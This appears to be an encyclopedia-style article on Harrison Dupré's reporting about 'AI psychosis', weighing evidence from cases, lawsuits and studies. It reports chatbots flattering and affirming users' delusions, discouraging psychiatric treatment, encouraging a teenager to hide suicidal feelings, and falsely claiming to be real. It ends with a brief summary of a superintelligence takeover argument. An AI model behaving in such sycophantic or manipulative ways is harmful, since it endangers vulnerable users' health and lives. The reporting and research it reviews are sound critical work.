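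Journalists and some clinicians use the term "AI psychosis" for delusions or mania that develop or worsen during heavy chatbot use. In September 2025, Harrison Dupré told Depresh Mode, a mental health podcast, that AI psychosis was not an official diagnosis and that she had no data on how many people had experienced it.

### The June 2025 investigations

Her first investigation, *People Are Becoming Obsessed with ChatGPT and Spiraling Into Severe Delusions* (2025), drew mostly on accounts from relatives, former partners and friends. One woman said her former husband called ChatGPT "Mama" and posted about being the messiah of a new AI religion. Another said her husband had wanted help with a screenplay and within weeks believed that he and ChatGPT had a mission to save the planet. A third said her sister had stopped taking medication for schizophrenia after ChatGPT told her she did not have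 the illness.

Some of these people gave Futurism screenshots. In one conversation, ChatGPT told a man it had detected evidence that the FBI was targeting him, compared him to Jesus and steered him away from mental health support. Nina Vasan, a Stanford University psychiatrist who reviewed the conversations, said the replies were making delusions worse.

Screenshots are good evidence of what ChatGPT wrote because they do not depend on anyone's memory. They are poorer evidence of how a conversation reached that point, because worried relatives choose which parts to share and the article quoted only short passages.

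*People Are Being Involuntarily Committed, Jailed After Spiraling Into "ChatGPT Psychosis"* (2025) appeared later that month. Its main case was a man whose wife said he had no history of mania, delusions or psychosis. About 12 weeks earlier, he had asked ChatGPT for help with a gardening and construction project. He moved on to philosophical conversations and came to believe that he had created a sentient AI and "broken" math and physics with it. He lost his job because of his behavior, stopped sleeping and rapidly lost weight. He urged his wife to talk to ChatGPT, but she saw only flattery. She and a friend went out to buy gas for the drive to the hospital, and when they returned he appeared to be attempting suicide. The friend called an ambulance, and the man was taken to the emergency room and then to a psychiatric facility against his will.

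Given this order of events, ChatGPT may have set off the delusions, or he may already have been entering a manic episode, which can itself cause sleeplessness, grand ideas and very long conversations. His wife's account doesn't show which came first.

Harrison Dupré also interviewed a man in his early 40s who had recovered. He had started a stressful job and used ChatGPT for administrative tasks, and ten days later he believed that the world was in danger and only he could save it. He admitted himself to a hospital after his wife called 911. He remembered little of the episode, which is common.

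The chat logs were more extensive for a man with schizophrenia who had formed a romantic relationship with Microsoft's Copilot. He told the chatbot he did not want to sleep and had decided not to take his medication. Copilot said it loved him and agreed to stay up late. Police later arrested him for a nonviolent offense, and he spent several weeks in jail before going to a mental health facility.

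Joseph Pierre, a psychiatrist at the University of California, San Francisco, reviewed details of the cases and some of the conversations. He agreed that they appeared to show delusional psychosis, even in people with no history of serious mental illness, and said he had seen similar cases in his own practice. His opinion supports the reporting, though he did not examine the people involved.

### Other outlets' early reports

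*Rolling Stone* described "ChatGPT-induced psychosis" in May 2025, before Futurism reported on the problem. Harrison Dupré's colleague Tangermann summarized that article for Futurism in *ChatGPT Users Are Developing Bizarre Delusions*. In 2023, the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard had already suggested that realistic chatbots might fuel delusions in people prone to psychosis. Harrison Dupré credited both Østergaard and *Rolling Stone* in her first investigation.

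*The New York Times* published its own investigation on 13 June, the same week as her first. Futurism's *ChatGPT Is Telling People With Psychiatric Problems to Go Off Their Meds* (2025) called it a follow-up, but the *Times* may well have been working on it before hers came out.

In July, *The Wall Street Journal* profiled a man hospitalized for psychosis, and in early August it reported on a large set of publicly indexed ChatGPT conversations. An awards entry for the *Journal*'s *The Dangerous Consequences of Chatbot Delusions* called the August story the first deep investigation of AI psychosis by a mainstream outlet, which is hard to reconcile with the *Times* story in June. But the August story added a useful kind of evidence, because worried relatives had not selected the conversations and the reporters still found chatbots reinforcing beliefs about religious awakenings and scientific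 discoveries.

### OpenAI's responses

In a short statement for the first investigation, OpenAI described ChatGPT as "factual, neutral, and safety-minded" and said it had safeguards against reinforcing harmful ideas. The company did not say whether it knew that users were having breakdowns.

In a second, longer statement, OpenAI said that people were forming bonds with ChatGPT and that the stakes were higher for vulnerable users. It said it was trying to reduce the ways ChatGPT might "unintentionally reinforce or amplify existing, negative behavior", wording that attributed the origin of the problem to the user. The company had also hired a psychiatrist. OpenAI had no recommendation when Futurism asked what relatives should do.

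Early that August, OpenAI also introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions. After a lawsuit over a teenager's death, it conceded that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations, and it later promised parental controls. Harrison Dupré told Depresh Mode that hiring a psychiatrist after releasing such a humanlike product was reactive. She compared the break reminder, which users can dismiss, to Netflix asking whether a viewer wants to keep watching.

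She also pointed to OpenAI's release of GPT-5, a less effusive model, the same month. Users who had grown attached to its predecessor, GPT-4o, protested, and OpenAI quickly made the old model available again. Harrison Dupré concluded that some features that harm users are also good for business.

OpenAI employees read some troubling conversations, but Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* reported that the team was tiny and could not keep up.

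### How a chatbot might feed a delusion

Harrison Dupré begins her explanation with sycophancy. Someone raises a mystical or scientific idea, and the chatbot praises and extends it. The user comes back with a bolder version and gets more praise. A friend would object at some point, but the chatbot often does not. Jared Moore, a Stanford researcher she interviewed, said language models look for the "most pleasing response", the one people would prefer.

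The second element is humanlike conversation, which makes the agreement seem to come from someone who understands. Some recovered users told her they had felt completely seen for the first time in their lives, and it was traumatic to discover that this was false.

The third is memory. In April 2025, OpenAI allowed ChatGPT to draw on a user's earlier conversations, so a name or theory from weeks before could reappear without prompting. Harrison Dupré said this felt "magical" to users. In the transcripts she read, ChatGPT put the names of friends and relatives into stories about trafficking rings and Egyptian gods. CBS News described a user, Micky Small, whose crisis began when she asked ChatGPT how long they had been working together. It said a year and a half, then suggested that they had been "building worlds" for much longer, and eventually told her that she was at least 12,000 years old.

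Harrison Dupré said the cases she heard about became markedly more severe after the April change. The timing is weaker evidence than it looks, partly because the cause could also be an update that OpenAI released that month and soon withdrew for being too sycophantic. She also routinely asks people about April, which may encourage them to connect their troubles with it. Her first investigation dated the memory feature to 2024, when OpenAI had introduced a more limited version, and some of her cases went back to 2023.

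She sorts the delusions into scientific, spiritual and romantic types, which often merge, and says many of them include a belief that the AI has become sentient. Hamilton Morrin, a psychiatrist at King's College London, and his colleagues found similar themes. In Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine*, Morrin described the effect as "a sort of echo chamber for one" and said the themes resembled those of much older delusions.

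### The Adam Raine case

Adam Raine's family filed the lawsuit that preceded OpenAI's August concession. Raine, a 16-year-old in California, had died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT. Other coverage often groups his death with AI psychosis. Harrison Dupré told Depresh Mode that it belonged in a different category because nothing in the lawsuit suggested that he was delusional or thought ChatGPT was sentient. He had treated the chatbot like a friend and talked openly about wanting to die.

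According to the lawsuit, ChatGPT encouraged him to hide his feelings from his family. Harrison Dupré compared this to an abusive relationship that isolates a person from anyone who might help. She said she had read the full complaint but not the underlying conversations.

When a user explicitly mentions suicide, a chatbot can direct them to help, and a company can test whether it does. But a delusion may begin as an ordinary conversation about physics, with no obvious point at which a safeguard should take effect.

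### Whether the users were already becoming ill

Some experts doubt that chatbots cause psychosis in healthy people. According to Columbia Magazine, they suspect that the reported cases involved people already close to serious mental illness. More than a million people worldwide develop schizophrenia or a related disorder each year. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users in 2025, so some of them would have become psychotic while using it even if it had no effect.

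Harrison Dupré argues that a chatbot can do damage whether it introduces a false belief or amplifies one the user already holds. In her first investigation, she wrote that the truth about cause and effect was "likely somewhere in between". She adds that some users had no known history of mental illness, according to them or their families. Her point about amplification is more convincing, because everyone who develops a psychotic disorder has a first episode, and before it the family may have nothing to report.

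Pierre later co-wrote a clinical case study of a woman with no history of psychosis or mania who developed psychosis while using a chatbot. Her delusions resolved but returned three months later, after she had stopped her antipsychotic medication and restarted prescription stimulants while continuing her heavy chatbot use. Because these factors overlapped, the chatbot's contribution cannot be determined from the relapse.

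A larger clinical study appeared in October 2026. Dolan (2026), in *“AI psychosis” appears rare but real*, reported that 61% of the cases at one large medical center involved people in their first episode of psychosis. This supports Harrison Dupré's observation that the problem is not confined to patients with a long history, though some of the first-episode patients might have become ill anyway. The word "rare" also contrasts with her first investigation, which called the phenomenon "extremely widespread" online. Hospital records miss people who never seek treatment, while social media posts make a small number of cases very visible.

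Research on transcripts has supported her account of what chatbots say. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) examined thousands of conversations from 19 users. According to Stanford (2026), the chatbots affirmed distorted beliefs and offered comfort and attention without criticism. QOSHE's *When AI Feels Real* (2026) added that conversations lasted twice as long when romantic interest appeared. Harrison Dupré covered the research in *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns* (2026). Nineteen users are too few to estimate how often this happens. All of them had become delusional, and without a comparison group the study cannot show how many people receive the same flattery and come to no harm.

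Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had very little data, so they simulated conversations between chatbots, some of which played vulnerable users. They built more than 2,000 scenarios from 18 publicly reported cases, according to MIT Media Lab's *the chatbot delusion crisis*. Such simulations can show how a chatbot tends to respond, but they cannot independently confirm the press reports they are based on.

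In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's users in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in their messages. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so this was roughly 560,000 people. The estimate was based on signs in text, not diagnoses. It gives some idea of how many people in crisis were using ChatGPT, but doesn't measure how many were in crisis because of it.

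Morrin and his colleagues have proposed the name "AI-associated delusions", which is more cautious than "ChatGPT psychosis" and fits the evidence better. According to the blogger valethrum, in *We Build Around It*, they chose it because the patients rarely had hallucinations or disordered thinking, and because it implies only that the delusions coincided with heavy chatbot use.

### Later reporting on chatbots and mental health

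For *ChatGPT Is Blowing Up Marriages as Spouses Use AI to Attack Their Partners*, published later in 2025, Harrison Dupré reviewed chat logs and court records and interviewed more than a dozen people who blamed chatbots for the end of a relationship. In one recording, a woman driving with her wife and children asked ChatGPT to judge the couple's arguments, and it took her side. Most of those interviewed were in the middle of a divorce, often with a custody dispute, and had reason to blame something other than themselves. Harrison Dupré acknowledged that some of the relationships may have been bad and that ChatGPT's advice may have been sound.

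*A Man Bought Meta's AI Glasses, and Ended Up Wandering the Desert* (January 2026) covers one of her best-documented cases, that of Daniel, an experienced software architect. She interviewed him and his relatives and compared their accounts with chat transcripts and social media posts.

Daniel bought glasses with Meta's chatbot built in in January 2024 and was soon talking to it for hours a day. That spring he moved to rural Utah, slept less and began using the chatbot on Meta's other platforms. In May he quit a job he had held for more than 20 years. He believed he was "the Omega", a figure who would unite human and artificial intelligence, and Meta AI called him "the pinnacle of consciousness". At night he drove into the desert to wait for aliens. When he talked about ending his life, the chatbot sometimes gave him a crisis line number, but more often it went along with his ideas. The delusions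 lasted about six months and left him with depression and, by his account, more than $500,000 of debt.

Daniel and his family said he had no history of mania or psychosis. But he had stopped drinking the year before, and he was isolated and short of sleep, which may also have contributed. His crisis involved a Meta chatbot and came a year before ChatGPT's April 2025 memory change, so such a crisis can happen without that change, though the change may have made some cases worse. Meta said it trained its chatbots to direct people in crisis to help.

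Harrison Dupré also reported on the danger to other people. In February 2026, Futurism said it had identified at least ten cases in which a chatbot reinforced a user's fixation on another person, leading to abuse, harassment or stalking. In *Woman Sues OpenAI, Saying ChatGPT Unleashed a Vicious Stalker Against Her* (2026), she described a lawsuit by a woman whose former boyfriend had used ChatGPT to write false psychological reports about her. The woman alleged that OpenAI had suspended his account over content about weapons, restored it after a human review and then failed to act on her complaint. OpenAI said it had suspended the relevant accounts and was reviewing the lawsuit. The article relied on the woman's court filings and other outlets' reporting, so it is weaker evidence of ChatGPT's role than Daniel's transcripts are.

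Dupré's *You Are Not Delusional... You Are Prophetic* (2026), published in July, covered a lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT had stoked the religious delusions of an Alabama woman who died by suicide. Her *New Paper Proposes What Really Causes AI Psychosis* (2026) described a paper's proposed explanation and the design features that might reinforce delusions.

Her October 2026 article, *The AI Chatbots That Tech Companies Are Aggressively Pushing to Billions of Users*, was about a paper in *JMIR Mental Health*. According to the headline, chatbots "appear to be causing" serious harm. In the body, she wrote more carefully that the researchers had drawn on existing studies and linked extensive use to severe outcomes. She also mentioned possible benefits, such as a short-term reduction in loneliness.

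### Accountability, regulation and AI risk

In the Depresh Mode interview, Harrison Dupré repeatedly called chatbots products. She argued that the public would not let a maker of aircraft or drugs release an unfinished product and fix it after people got hurt, and that AI companies should be accountable in the same way.

She thought disclaimers were inadequate, and cited the case of Thongbue Wongbandue, a cognitively impaired man whose death Reuters had reported. A Meta chatbot told him that it was real and suggested that they meet, and he died after a fall on the way. Meta labels its chatbots as AI, but Harrison Dupré called relying on that label "a bit feeble". She thought terms of service were no better, because companies write them to limit liability. She suggested a five-minute tutorial on what a chatbot cannot do and what its users should avoid. This might help many people, but it probably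 would not have helped Daniel, who had worked on machine learning projects and knew more about the technology than any short tutorial could teach.

She said there were almost no federal rules specific to AI and only scattered state ones, such as Illinois's ban on marketing chatbots as therapists. She blamed the technology industry's lobbying power and the argument that regulation would help China win. Older laws still applied. *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes* reported that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, had received seven complaints that chatbots had caused or amplified delusions and paranoia.

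Harrison Dupré accepted that AI might one day destroy the world ("Sure, maybe"), but said she was "much more interested in what's happening right now". Her examples were users losing touch with reality, teenagers discussing suicide with a chatbot and poorly paid content moderators in Africa working without psychological care. She thought the industry preferred to talk about national security or a distant catastrophe.

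The AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue for the opposite priority in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that developers cannot choose exactly what goals an AI system acquires in training, and that a system far more capable than people would pursue its own goals at humanity's expense. In their view, people have to prevent this mistake before such a system exists, because nobody would survive to learn from it and correct it, as society can with a faulty product.

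Soares does not treat present harm as a distraction. In September 2025, he told *The Guardian* that the Raine case was a warning, because ChatGPT had behaved in a way its makers never intended. Harrison Dupré's complaint about the industry also does not fit him or Yudkowsky, since both want governments to stop AI companies from building superintelligence.
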